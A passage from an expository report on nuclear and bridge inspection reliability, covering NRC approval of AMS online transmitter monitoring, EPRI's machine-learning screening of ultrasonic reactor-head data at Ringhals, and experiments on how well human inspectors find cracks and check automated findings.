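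NRC staff asked AMS whether its method used neural networks or similar models, which use past plant data to predict what a sensor should read. AMS (2021) replied in draft answers that it sought approval only for the two kinds of averaging, and that a plant wanting to use another technique would have to ask the NRC separately. A learned model could have an advantage if it predicted pressure partly from temperature sensors, because it might then detect four pressure transmitters drifting together. But using it would also require evidence that it had not learned to treat slow drift as normal.

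### Checking one transmitter from every set

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant on the east coast of England, has used online monitoring for well over a decade. Shumaker and Hashemian (2019), both of AMS, report that the plant's technicians calibrate every flagged transmitter plus one from each redundant set. If the technicians choose a different transmitter each time, a set of four on an 18-month cycle takes four outages, so each transmitter gets a manual check at least every six years, even if the software never flags it.

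Checking one sensor can show whether all four have drifted together. If a technician finds C accurate, and A, B and D agree with it, then all four must be close to the true pressure. If C is 20 psi low, the other three are probably low too, and the technician should check them.

The practice also helps when three transmitters drift and the software flags the fourth, which is accurate. If the scheduled check falls on one of the three that drifted, technicians find during the same outage that the flagged transmitter is accurate and the scheduled one is wrong.

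AMS argued that American plants did not need this precaution. It cited calibration records from more than 40 plants between 1990 and 2010, and results from 11 operating cycles at Sizewell B, each covering nearly 200 transmitters. It found no shared drift in either set.

NRC staff were not convinced. They knew of an American plant where three of four sensors had drifted together, and of six pressure switches that had all shifted by about the same amount because of their design. In its draft reply, AMS pointed out that the switches were a different kind of device, but did not address the three sensors.

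The staff also objected that the records came from frequently calibrated transmitters. Each calibration corrects a small drift before it can grow, so the records show little about how transmitters would drift over a much longer interval.

Even for ordinary intervals, the Sizewell record does not rule out shared drift. If the transmitters were all in sets of four, 11 cycles would provide about 550 observations of a set over one cycle. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule used for lead pipes, the rate of shared drift could still be as high as about 0.5% per set per cycle. At that rate, a plant with 50 sets would have a case roughly every four cycles. The real uncertainty is larger because these are repeated observations of the same sets.

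### How a more modest claim won approval

In 2000 the NRC approved an earlier method from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, subject to 14 stipulations. Plants had to calibrate at least one transmitter from each set every fuel cycle, and all of them within eight years. Sizewell B later adopted a similar practice.

No American plant ever used the approval. One applied in 2006 but withdrew after the NRC questioned how it had met some of the stipulations. The industry considered a few of them too restrictive and expensive, according to the Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018), a summary of a grant that paid AMS to resolve the problem.

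AMS submitted its own method in July 2020. It told the NRC that the earlier method was meant to verify a transmitter's calibration, while its own was "just a simple procedure" for deciding whether a transmitter needed a manual check. The distinction matters because an average of several plant sensors is not a traceable standard, an issue that one of the 14 stipulations addressed. Under AMS's approach, a technician with traceable equipment still performs any calibration.

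Most transmitters are not flagged. If the software finds no drift and nobody checks the transmitter, the plant is relying on the software's result instead of a calibration. NRC staff recognised this and wrote that the method effectively compared transmitters with each other instead of with a traceable standard.

Along with its more modest claim, AMS proposed fewer manual checks than the method of 2000. In January 2021 the company maintained that a transmitter needed calibrating only if the monitoring had flagged it. The NRC insisted on a maximum interval between calibrations, which it calls a backstop. In talking points for a meeting that February, AMS (2021) offered to work out a backstop. It noted that British regulators had approved one of eight years for Sizewell B in 2006, and suggested that 16 years might now be reasonable.

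The NRC completed its safety evaluation on 11 August 2021. The next month, Holonich (2021) confirmed in *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* that AMS's revised report was acceptable within the limits of that evaluation.

### Backstops, slow sensors and untested readings

Under the approved method, a backstop is the longest time that a set may run without a manual calibration of at least one of its transmitters. The plant calculates a backstop for each set, makes it shorter where calibration records suggest a greater risk of shared drift, and can adjust it as monitoring data accumulate. The scheduled calibration also restores the link to a traceable standard.

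A long backstop is a much weaker safeguard than Sizewell's practice. At Sizewell, shared drift can go unnoticed for about 18 months before a technician checks one of the affected transmitters. With a six-year backstop, for example, it could go unnoticed for six years. If technicians checked one transmitter in a set of four every six years, in rotation, an unflagged transmitter could wait 24 years for a manual check. AMS advertises calibration intervals of up to 12 or more operating cycles, or at least 18 years if each cycle lasts 18 months.

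Drift monitoring can also miss a transmitter that gives the right reading too slowly. In a fast-moving accident, this delay could postpone a shutdown. Engineers had identified 35 ways for these transmitters to fail, and the NRC draft accepts that drift monitoring can detect 31. Three of the other four involve thickening of the fluid inside the transmitter, each in a different design. The fourth is a partial blockage of small holes that the fluid passes through in one design.

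Many plants had already stopped testing response time, partly because they expected routine calibration to reveal a sluggish transmitter. Dropping routine calibration would remove that justification as well, so the NRC requires each plant to reconsider it. (The draft also notes that routine calibration does not test for the slow response that a blockage causes, so the original justification was weak for at least that fault.)

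AMS proposes finding transmitters that respond slowly through noise analysis, which would involve recording the signal 2,000 times a second for an hour. Pressure in a running plant fluctuates slightly all the time, and a healthy transmitter follows the rapid changes while a sluggish one smooths them out. According to Florida Power & Light, Seabrook and St. Lucie had both dropped their response-time tests and would rely on noise analysis instead.

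A plant in normal operation may never approach the pressure at which its safety systems act, so agreement at everyday pressures does not prove that a transmitter would be accurate at that limit. Data from start-up and shutdown cover more of the range. If those data are not enough, the plant must show by analysis that the transmitter can be trusted over the rest of the range, or keep calibrating it on the old schedule. AMS accepted that transmitters measuring pressure in the containment building might have to stay out of the programme, because they normally operate at the bottom of their range.

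The limit for flagging a transmitter has to be stricter than the tolerance in the plant's existing safety calculations, but not so strict that it flags sound transmitters. The signal may pass through other equipment on its way to the plant computer, and any of it could introduce an error. The NRC requires plants to attribute an error to the transmitter until tests show another source. This will cause some unnecessary checks, but it prevents an analyst from dismissing real drift as a computer fault.

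In online monitoring, analysts do the formal analysis only once per operating cycle. One analyst prepares a report, another person reviews it independently, and technicians check the flagged transmitters by the next refuelling outage. Operators continue their routine comparisons of the readings between reports, so they can catch a large error earlier. Technicians must also check any transmitter that the monitoring did not cover during the cycle. The track waiver does not automatically require a similar check for miles that the machine fails to measure.

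### American reactors since 2021

Each plant needs an amendment to its licence before it can use the method. Southern Nuclear, which operates plants in Georgia and Alabama, obtained all of the first six:

| Reactors | Licence request | NRC decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 1 and 2 | December 2022 | Approved June 2023 |
| Farley 1 and 2, Hatch 1 and 2 | May 2024 | Approved January 2025 |
| Turkey Point 3 and 4, St. Lucie 1 and 2, Point Beach 1 and 2, Seabrook | October 2025 | No published decision found by early October 2026 |

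AMS describes Vogtle as the first plant to use the approved method. The third row is the request from NextEra, which asked the NRC to decide within a year of accepting it for review. On an undated page, AMS gives the same total of six approved reactors and counts 11 more with requests submitted, so other companies have presumably applied too.

The main attraction for plants is less work during outages. AMS, the vendor, estimates that a typical large American pressurised-water reactor, with four cooling loops, could avoid about 100 transmitter calibrations per cycle and save millions of dollars over its life.

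### Wrong flags and missed drift at Sizewell B

The best evidence about errors comes from a period when Sizewell B ran online monitoring and manual calibration side by side. AMS compared the results, and the NRC's draft summarises the comparison. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the monitoring flagged a transmitter that the technician found did not need adjusting. In about 0.5%, the technician found a problem that the monitoring had missed.

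For a plant with 200 transmitters, these rates would mean about 35 false alarms and one miss per cycle. The summary does not give the number of transmitters that really needed adjusting, which is necessary to calculate the detection rate. The table assumes 10%, the share that the draft reports from calibration data elsewhere:

| | Needed adjusting | Did not need adjusting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
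| Flagged | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 145 | 146 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

On this assumption, the detection rate is 95% and the precision is 35%. But if only two of the 200 transmitters needed adjusting, the same single miss would mean the monitoring caught only half of the faulty ones.

AMS told the NRC that the Sizewell comparison showed "over 99% conservative agreement". That figure apparently counts false alarms as agreement because an unnecessary check does not make the plant less safe. By this measure, software that flagged every transmitter would score 100%. Accepting false alarms to keep the miss rate low is still reasonable, because the alternative was to check every transmitter. In the illustration, Sizewell's practice would require at most 104 checks per outage (54 flagged transmitters and one from each of 50 sets) instead of 200.

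Manual calibration is also an imperfect standard for judging the monitoring. In other comparisons that AMS gave the NRC, most of the few disagreements seemed to come from mistakes in the manual work, such as an imprecise procedure or faulty test equipment. This explanation is plausible, but AMS designed the method and sells the software. Repeating the manual check with different equipment would better show which result was wrong.

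Plants that stop routine calibration can no longer make this comparison for most of their transmitters. No comparable results from the six American reactors appear to be public. Backstop checks are good at finding shared drift, but they will reveal few individual misses. With 50 sets and a six-year backstop, technicians would make about 12 checks per outage. At the miss rate in the table, technicians at one plant would find a missed transmitter about once every 17 years. Pooled results from all 17 reactors that AMS counts would include one or two missed transmitters per cycle, enough to estimate the miss rate within several years.

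## Reactor vessel inspections: software that screens ultrasonic data for human analysts

In a pressurised-water reactor, 60 to 80 metal tubes called head penetrations pass through the thick steel lid so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. Heat, pressure and contact with the cooling water can crack these tubes. Inspection companies scan them with ultrasound during refuelling outages, and analysts then search the recordings for cracks.

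In 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden began using machine learning, with official approval, to screen ultrasonic data from reactor vessel inspections. The software marks suspicious sections of data, and a qualified analyst decides what they are. The software is a trained model, unlike the averaging that finds drifting sensors, so people have to test it on cracks whose positions they already know.

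### Four miles of mostly normal data

A probe moves over the inside of each tube, sends sound into the metal and records what comes back. Analysts look for two signs of a crack. The tip of a crack scatters sound, which leaves a small arc in the image. A crack that starts on the inner surface also interrupts a wave that normally travels straight through.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) developed the screening software with the Finnish company Trueflaw. According to *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in EPRI's own magazine, EPRI Journal, one vessel head produces the equivalent of four miles of data, and the part that deserves a closer look may be a quarter of an inch long. A study for the NRC estimated that reading the data takes about 90 minutes per penetration, which comes to 117 hours for a head with 78 penetrations. Analysts work around the clock in shifts because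 the reactor is offline.

Human analysts sometimes miss cracks that the probe recorded. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, examine two American cases. In one, at Shearon Harris, analysts overlooked a 0.26-inch indication in 2012, and reviewers found it in the data the following year. According to the root cause analysis, the indication was hard to detect, but NRC inspectors also noted cramped quarters, noise and long hours.

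At Palisades, a leak in 2018 led investigators to a crack that had been growing for 12 years. Analysts had seen its signal and attributed it to the shape of the tube. Their training had focused on cracks that start on the outside, and they compared each scan only with the one before, which hid the growth. Neither plant had a second analyst read the data independently.

### How people and procedures qualify

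Analysts must pass a test on mock-ups, which are pieces of metal with deliberately built-in flaws. The requirement dates from a loss of trust in the 1980s, when inspectors were failing to find stress corrosion cracks in the pipes of boiling-water reactors. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) reports that regulators were close to forcing shutdowns. In 1989 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published Appendix VIII, a set of rules requiring a demonstration that inspectors, procedures and equipment can find and size flaws. Utilities had until 1997 to comply fully.

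EPRI runs the American programme in Charlotte, North Carolina, where it keeps more than 700 mock-ups. The tests are blind, so candidates do not know where the flaws are or how many to expect. A procedure has to make every flaw in its scope detectable, while a candidate has to detect enough of the flaws without making too many false calls (false alarms).

Sweden uses an open test, on pieces that inspectors may study beforehand, and then a blind test. Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped in American ones, and the Swedish qualification body approved them.

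### Who looks at the unmarked data

The consequences of a missed crack depend on whether anyone reads the data that the software did not mark:

| Arrangement | Where it stood by August 2026 | A crack that the software does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks regions, and an analyst reads everything | First outage at Ringhals | The analyst can still find it |
| The analyst reads only the marked regions | Apparently the later outage at Ringhals | Nobody looks at it |
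| The software decides alone | Not in use for vessel heads | Nobody looks at it |

When the analyst reads only the regions that the software marks, a human reviews perhaps 2% of the data, and the software in effect classifies the rest as free of cracks without human review.

Reading only the marked regions can still find more cracks than a tired analyst would find without software. Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 cracks, and an analyst working without software finds 900. The software marks 980 of them, and the analyst correctly recognises 97% of the marked cracks. An analyst who reads only the marked regions then misses about 49 cracks (20 unmarked and 29 misjudged), roughly half the 100 missed without software. An analyst who also reads the unmarked data, and still finds 90% of the cracks there, finds 18 of the 20 and misses about 31 in total. With these detection rates, reading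 only the marked regions finds more cracks than reading everything without software if the software marks at least 93% of them.

A fairer comparison would be with two analysts who each read all the data separately, as one inspection vendor already arranges. If their misses were unrelated, they would both overlook ten cracks in 1,000. The real number would be higher because some cracks are hard for everyone to find, but it could easily be below 49. EPRI (2025) suggests that the software can support the required second review and reduce the number of examiners needed. A utility that replaces its second reader with the software could therefore miss more cracks.

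Analysis with no human review would need substantial additional evidence and changes to regulations, according to EPRI Journal. EPRI's model catches cracks partly because its threshold is low enough that it also marks a great deal that turns out to be harmless. Without an analyst to check the marks, the plant would have to treat every one as a crack or raise the threshold and miss more real cracks.

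At three American plants, utility staff use the software outside the official inspection to help review their contractor's results. EPRI says this use needs no qualification. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance on nuclear inspection in Europe. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that the model needs qualification however an inspector uses it, because even a supposedly independent second opinion can sway the analyst. A utility could reduce this influence by showing the software's marks only after the contractor's analysts have recorded their own findings.

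Inspectors have used software of this general kind for longer on steam generators, whose thin tubes carry hot water from the reactor. They check the tubes by using a coil to induce eddy currents in the metal, which a crack disturbs. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* that automated analysis already supports the people who evaluate these signals. This is encouraging, but a good record on thin tubes does not carry over to ultrasound in thick welds, where the weld itself produces confusing echoes.

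### EPRI's trials

EPRI ran its best-documented trial at an American plant in early 2022, alongside the official inspection. EPRI's analysts and the plant's inspection company separately analyzed the same ultrasonic recordings.

They started with data from the previous outage. The model marked about 5% of it, and the analysts finished in four hours. They estimated that the job would otherwise take nearly three days. Many of the marks came from a harmless feature at the end of the tubes. EPRI retrained the model on site with three of the plant's files, and the share of marked data fell to 2%.

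The retrained model then screened the new recordings from all 78 penetrations. It again marked about 2% of the data, which reduced the length to review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. The analysts read the marked data in about four minutes per penetration, or just over five hours in total, even though they also recorded a reason for every mark.

EPRI reports that this gave the same results as the traditional analysis and that the marked regions contained every relevant location. But it does not say how many cracks there were. If there were none, the agreement shows only that neither the software nor the analysts raised a false alarm. Even if there were a few, both could have missed the same one.

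About 56% of the marks came from echoes at the weld or from mechanical features of the tube, and EPRI thinks an analyst should look at these. Only about 13% had no identifiable cause. Analysts therefore spent most of their time on genuine features, though hardly any of these were likely to be cracks.

EPRI also gave the model old recordings from an American plant where analysts had missed or misread cracks on the inner surface at several inspections in a row. EPRI does not name the plant, but the description fits Palisades. The model marked 13% of the data and included every flawed region each time. This is stronger evidence than the field trial because the cracks were real and people had failed to identify them.

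EPRI's 2025 guide for utilities reports that review time fell from four days to about four hours in one field trial, and from several days to under three hours at a utility. These savings depend on analysts not reading the data that the software leaves unmarked.

### Ringhals

According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), Wesdyne was the inspection company at Ringhals and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved the method. Vattenfall, the plant's owner, wanted the software to screen all the data before any analyst saw it. EPRI's programme manager, Leif Esp, called this "kind of an aggressive first step".

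In the blind test, the software had to mark every known flaw before any analyst could take part. It did so, and the analysts then made their own decisions with access to the full recordings. All of them passed, but the result is less impressive because EPRI did not publish the number of flaws, the number of analysts tested or the usual pass rate without software.

Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive outages in 2025. In the first, analysts distrusted it and also read all the data themselves. Esp says that within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and the plant relied on it fully from the start of the second outage.

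It was sensible for analysts to read all the data at first, but a few days of agreement with the software could not justify much confidence in it, because EPRI Journal does not report that the tubes had any cracks to miss. The blind test is better evidence because it gave the software real opportunities to fail.

### Tests by two national laboratories

The NRC pays Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test this kind of software independently. Their published results concern welds rather than vessel heads, so they are not direct evidence about the model at Ringhals.

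Pacific Northwest bought Box, a related commercial system from Trueflaw. The laboratory scanned mock-ups of the welds that join pipes of one metal to nozzles of another, following the procedure that had produced the system's training data. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, made by heating and cooling the metal, and a few were notches cut with electrical sparks. A senior ultrasonic inspector compared every mark with the known flaws in the metal.

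The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws (95% confidence bounds of about 81% to 99%) and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 44% even after the inspector had set aside repeated marks on the same flaw, which implies about 47 false alarms alongside the 37 detections. An analyst who reviews the marks could reject the false alarms, but could not find the three missed flaws without reading the unmarked data.

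Elen also reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. That is the right trade-off for a screening tool. However, if the developer had learned which flaws the April version missed, finding every flaw in the same mock-ups would be weaker evidence than finding every flaw in new ones.

Researchers at Oak Ridge built their own models to find out what makes them fail. In one experiment they trained a neural network on images from a steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on two pipe sections. They also tried an anomaly detector, which marks whatever looks unusual.

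| Model | Test piece | Flawed images detected | Sound images wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network classifier | Pipe with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts | 262 of 270 | 0 of 327 |
| Anomaly detector | Same pipe | 268 of 269 | 183 of 327 |
| Neural network classifier | Pipe with three fatigue cracks | 0 of 128 | 0 of 352 |

The classifier did very well on one pipe but found none of the cracks in the other. The researchers describe one of the second pipe's cracks as small, one as along the edge and one as inside the weld. The classifier's accuracy on that pipe was still 73%, because most of the images showed sound metal.

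Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, explain part of the difference. Models trained on simple saw cuts can recognise real cracks unless something complicates the signal, as inspecting through a weld does. The type, size and position of a flaw also affected the results, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers cropped or amplified the test images differently from the training images. A plant could therefore make a good model less accurate by changing a setting in the software that prepares its data.

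### What 29 detections out of 29 can show

Lindgren (2024), in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, argues that engineers who manage the safety of a structure need statistical bounds on what an inspection method can do. The usual calculation resembles the one for lead pipes. If a method detects a share *d* of all flaws, the chance that it finds *n* flaws out of *n* is

dⁿ, so with d = 0.9 and n = 29, 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

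A method with a detection rate of 90% or less would achieve a perfect score on 29 flaws less than 5% of the time. So 29 detections in 29 independent trials support a rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. With 28 flaws the chance is 5.2%, which just fails. Higher rates take many more flaws:

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
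| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If the software misses three flaws, a test needs at least 76 flaws to support a claim of 90% detection. The April version of Box missed three of 40, so it falls well short. Good software can also fail the 29-flaw test, because a model that detects 95% of flaws would find all 29 only 23% of the time.

The trials have to be independent, so scanning one crack from 29 positions is a poor substitute for scanning 29 cracks. Oak Ridge's 270 flawed images of one pipe show only seven flaws. If the model had detected all seven, and its results for images of the same flaw tended to agree, the result would support a detection rate of only about 65%.

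A perfect score also applies only to flaws like those in the test. If all 29 cracks were deep, the result would be weak evidence about shallow ones. EPRI's original training data for vessel heads contained only cracks that ran along the tube. EPRI represented cracks that run around the tube with virtual flaws, which are artificial crack signals added to real recordings. Its later practice test included cracks in both directions, and the model marked every flaw in more than five times the data that a procedure qualification normally requires.

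In that practice test the model marked between 13% and 59% of the data. EPRI reasonably explains that the mock-ups are full of flaws, but this makes the test less like the real job. In the examination, many marks indicate a crack, whereas at a plant an analyst may dismiss hundreds of harmless marks before reaching a real crack, if there is one at all. A candidate can pass the examination and still succumb to automation bias at a plant.

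### When the model changes

After qualification, the developers keep the model frozen so that the same recording always produces the same marks. Under EPRI's proposed process, the qualification body receives the frozen version before the test, and any later change to the model invalidates the result. To allow further learning, ENIQ's guidance describes using one frozen model for inspections while a second trains on the new data. Nobody uses the second model's results until it has also qualified.

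In the 2022 field trial, retraining the model on site removed 60% of the marks before the official examination began, and EPRI checked on benchmark data that detection had not suffered. In an official inspection, the retrained model would have counted as new and unqualified. That is inconvenient, but the caution seems justified, because EPRI had taught the model to ignore a feature at the end of the tube. The model might now miss a crack near that feature, and testing on the benchmark data would reveal this only if the data included such cracks.

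A retrained model therefore needs a test on every kind of flaw it is supposed to find, including those it found before. The test should also include new flaws beside the harmless feature that prompted the retraining, and it should measure the false alarm rate again. The developers must not have used any of the test data, since a model can score well on recordings it was trained on. If the false alarm rate has risen a lot, analysts should repeat their part of the test, because they would be reviewing a different mixture of marks.

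Requalification is fairly quick because software can read stored recordings in minutes, so nobody has to scan the mock-ups again. It is harder to maintain a supply of secret recordings, which become somewhat less useful whenever a developer learns the results. EPRI is still working out a process for requalification, and NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a presentation on a qualification protocol for AI at a January meeting with the industry.

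Probes, scanning set-ups and tube surfaces still change after the model is frozen, and it can fail on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. ENIQ recommends watching the false alarm rate as an early warning, because there are far more chances for error on sound metal than on cracks. EPRI's tests partly support this. On the old recordings with cracks, most of which came from an unfamiliar set-up, the model marked 13% of the data instead of the usual few per cent.

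Oak Ridge's classifier raised no false alarms on the pipe where it missed every crack, so a manager watching the false-alarm rate would have seen a perfect result. An unusually *low* number of marks should therefore prompt an investigation too. A more direct check would be to insert virtual flaws into copies of each outage's recordings and count how many the model marks. This would test the model on that outage's probes and settings, but the result would depend on how realistic the artificial signals were.

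### Does the software take only the easy work?

Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, who leads the work at EPRI, told EPRI Journal that "AI can do the easy job and leave the hard work for the inspectors." The software can go through the large amount of normal data, leaving inspectors to decide what unusual signals mean.

There is good evidence that the paging is bad for people. Shearon Harris is one example, and Sanquist and Harrison found consistent effects of fatigue and distraction in research on doctors who read medical images. Experienced analysts are also retiring. If the industry runs short of certified analysts, as Elen and colleagues think it may, the realistic alternative to software could be fewer analysts working longer shifts.

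But searching is difficult as well as monotonous. A quarter of an inch in four miles is hard to spot, and if the model misses it, no analyst will review that difficult decision. Screening also helps mainly with failures to see an abnormality, which made up about 42% of mistakes in the medical studies. The other 58% came from faulty reasoning and other biases.

The analysts at Palisades reasoned from a false belief that cracks did not start on the inside, and software that marked the crack would have sent it to those same analysts. The software might still have helped, because EPRI says it makes data from several outages easier to compare, and the crack's growth was clear to anyone who looked far enough back. Requiring a second analyst to review any mark that reappears at the same place would address the problem more directly.

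The risk that analysts will lose practice is harder to assess. Analysts learn to recognise an abnormal weld by reading many normal ones. In the 2022 trial, reading time fell from roughly 117 hours, by the NRC study's estimate, to about five. A newcomer trained this way would see mostly odd signals and very little ordinary data. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that accurate systems lead experts in several fields to verify less and to become worse at noticing when the automation fails. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens to ultrasonic analysts, and the software has been in official use for too short a time to tell.

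A plant could keep its analysts in practice by having them read the complete recordings from eight of the 78 penetrations at each outage. This would take about 12 hours and preserve most of the saving. Cracks are so rare that these eight would seldom contain one that the software had missed. Adding virtual flaws to the recordings would give analysts something to find and let the plant measure how many they found. Staff would have to keep a secure record of which flaws were virtual, so that nobody repaired a sound tube or dismissed a real crack as part of the exercise.

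## Experiments on how well people check automated findings

Ordinary inspections rarely show how many faults people miss, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew where the defects were, or planted mistakes in a report for people to check. Some tested people working without software, and those results are the fair standard for judging a machine.

### Bridge inspectors without software

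American states inspect highway bridges mostly by eye, under national standards from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how reliable these inspections are. In the study, 49 working inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven bridges.

In a routine inspection, the inspector gives each main part of a bridge a rating from 0 to 9. Inspectors who rated the same part of the same bridge gave it four or five different ratings on average. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that only 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average, and 95% within two. The inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good parts too low and poor parts too high. Software trained on such ratings would probably reproduce this bias.

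The inspectors did much worse on small cracks. In more than 300 checks of steel details with signs of a small weld crack, they correctly reported 12, a detection rate below 4%. Seven of the 44 inspectors who did the task made all 12 correct reports. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested crack detection in more detail. They built a frame at Purdue University to imitate a steel highway bridge, with 147 painted specimens and 70 known cracks. Thirty working inspectors from public agencies and private firms used a lift to examine the specimens up close, taking just over four hours on average.

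| | Average inspector | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, out of 70 | 46 (65%) | 22 to 60 (31% to 86%) |
| False calls | 90 | 14 to 268 |

Only about a third of the cracks the average inspector reported were real. Inspectors who reported more false cracks did not find more real ones.

Longer cracks were easier to find. The inspectors detected 46% of cracks between ½ inch and 1 inch long, and 91% of those between 5 and 5½ inches. On the fitted curve, the chance of detection reaches 50% at 1 inch but 90% only at 5½ inches. Length alone did not determine whether a crack was found, however. All 30 inspectors missed a 3¼-inch crack beside a weld, while 23 found a ½-inch crack at a rivet hole.

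Eleven inspectors also found 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, and 4% of those in the frame when they looked at it from the ground. Both tests were somewhat unfair. Rust had gradually covered the cracks in the unpainted steel, whereas on a real bridge the crack's movement would keep its surface fresh. In the test from the ground, some cracks were impossible to see.

Experience did not help the inspectors find cracks. The researchers estimated that each additional year lowered the chance of finding one by 0.2 percentage points. Most of the inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, so they had had little chance to learn from them.

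Software that found 75% of the painted cracks would find more than the average inspector but fewer than the best one. Comparing software with a perfect inspector therefore sets too high a standard, but a company that relies on an inspector to catch whatever the software misses may greatly overestimate how many of those cracks the inspector will find.

### When faults are rare

Cracks were common in the Purdue experiment, which gave the inspectors an advantage they lack at work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants were volunteers searching cluttered images in a laboratory, not inspectors.

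A simple model shows how this can happen even if an inspector's eyesight and skill stay the same. Suppose cracks look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless scratches. An inspector who reports everything above the midpoint between the two averages finds 84% of the cracks and raises a false alarm on 16% of the scratches. If years without a crack raise the inspector's threshold for reporting by one standard deviation, false alarms fall to 2%, but detection falls to 50%.

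The Purdue results fit the first half of this pattern, since inspectors who knew they were taking a crack-finding test reported many things that were not cracks. In ordinary work, where an inspector might go months without seeing a crack, the model predicts fewer false calls and a detection rate below 65%. Neither bridge study can test this prediction, because neither varied how common the cracks were. The effect seems likely to carry over to trained inspectors, but it is unclear how strongly.

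Software changes how rare faults are in the material people review. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 parts, almost one in five of the flagged parts was faulty, compared with about one in 1,950 of the rest. Finding faults among the flagged parts is therefore easier than searching all the parts, and finding them among the rest is harder. When a company asks people to recheck unflagged data as a precaution, they are most likely to miss faults.

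### Checking an aid that makes mistakes

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied what people do when they receive a finished list of defects from software. The task imitated the inspection of welds on canisters for spent nuclear fuel. In these inspections, software analyses eddy-current data and lists each defect signal with its position and size, and an inspector then checks and signs the list.

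The participants were 70 trainees in materials testing, not working inspectors, and none had evaluated this kind of data before. Each trainee received seven images containing 36 genuine signals, along with a report that the software had supposedly produced. Bertović had actually written the report and put seven mistakes in it: three missed signals, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. She told half of the trainees that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct". She also recorded many of the trainees' screens to see whether they enlarged and measured the signals themselves.

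The trainees accepted some of the software's mistakes and rejected some of its correct results. Overall, their changes made the sizes in the report less reliable. Bertović links the acceptance of mistakes to automation bias, less checking and a reluctance to take risks. She thinks the trainees may have rejected correct results because they misunderstood the task, which would be less worrying for a company with experienced staff.

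Telling the trainees different things about the software made no significant difference to how they rated it, probably because its report was so poor. Of the 38 items to judge (36 signals and two false alarms), the software had got seven wrong, and anyone who measured a few signals could see that it was unreliable. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the more dangerous case, in which software is right for a thousand items in a row and then misses a crack.

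People can reject good advice from software as often as they accept bad advice. Bertović reviews laboratory studies of software that spots military targets. People who had seen the software fail often preferred their own judgment even when the software was better. In one set of studies, between 67% and 84% of participants did so. If an inspection company introduces an aid with many obvious false alarms, some of its staff will probably ignore it.

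Professionals may not behave as students do. In aviation experiments that Bertović describes, making people accountable for their decisions affected how students used an automated aid, but not how professional pilots used it. The more experienced pilots were also less likely to notice when the automation had failed to report something.

### When a second inspector checks the first

Companies often add a second person to guard against one person's mistakes. German nuclear standards require two inspectors, one for the plant's owner and one for the authority, to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. But practitioners from the chemical industry and other fields told Bertović that a supervisor usually just reads the inspector's report sheet, which can reveal a missing signature but not a crack that the inspector overlooked.

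Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work, gives psychologists a reason to doubt the value of having two people do a check. Bertović looked for it in two further experiments. In the first, people searched 20 ultrasonic images containing 37 defect signals, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work afterwards. Their results were about the same both times. They missed one signal on average and sized five or six wrongly.

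In the second experiment, 55 people, most of them trainees, checked a report supposedly written by a partner about the same images. It contained 13 mistakes: three missed signals, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Bertović told some of them that the partner was very experienced, expecting them to check less carefully, but they didn't. Both groups detected more signals than the report listed and removed false alarms, and only five people rated the partner's work above their own.

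This is encouraging, but about a third of the report was wrong, so it was hard to believe that the partner was experienced. Bertović herself suggests that people worked harder to compensate for a colleague who was obviously doing badly. They wouldn't get that warning from a good colleague who makes one mistake a year.

Earlier experiments, mostly with students, do show that people make less effort when they share a task. In one that Bertović reviews, Manzey and colleagues asked people to supervise an automated system. Those who believed a partner was also watching checked the system less often and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The drop in effort was smaller when they knew they would get feedback on their own performance. In a flight simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two were no better than people working alone at avoiding the automation's mistakes.

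Two people also tend to miss the same things. At Purdue, all 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks. If each inspector had an independent 65% chance of finding any given crack, the chance of all 30 missing it would be 0.35³⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Some cracks must have been nearly impossible to see, as with the X-ray images of welds, so a different method, such as a dye that seeps into cracks, might have helped more than another inspector.

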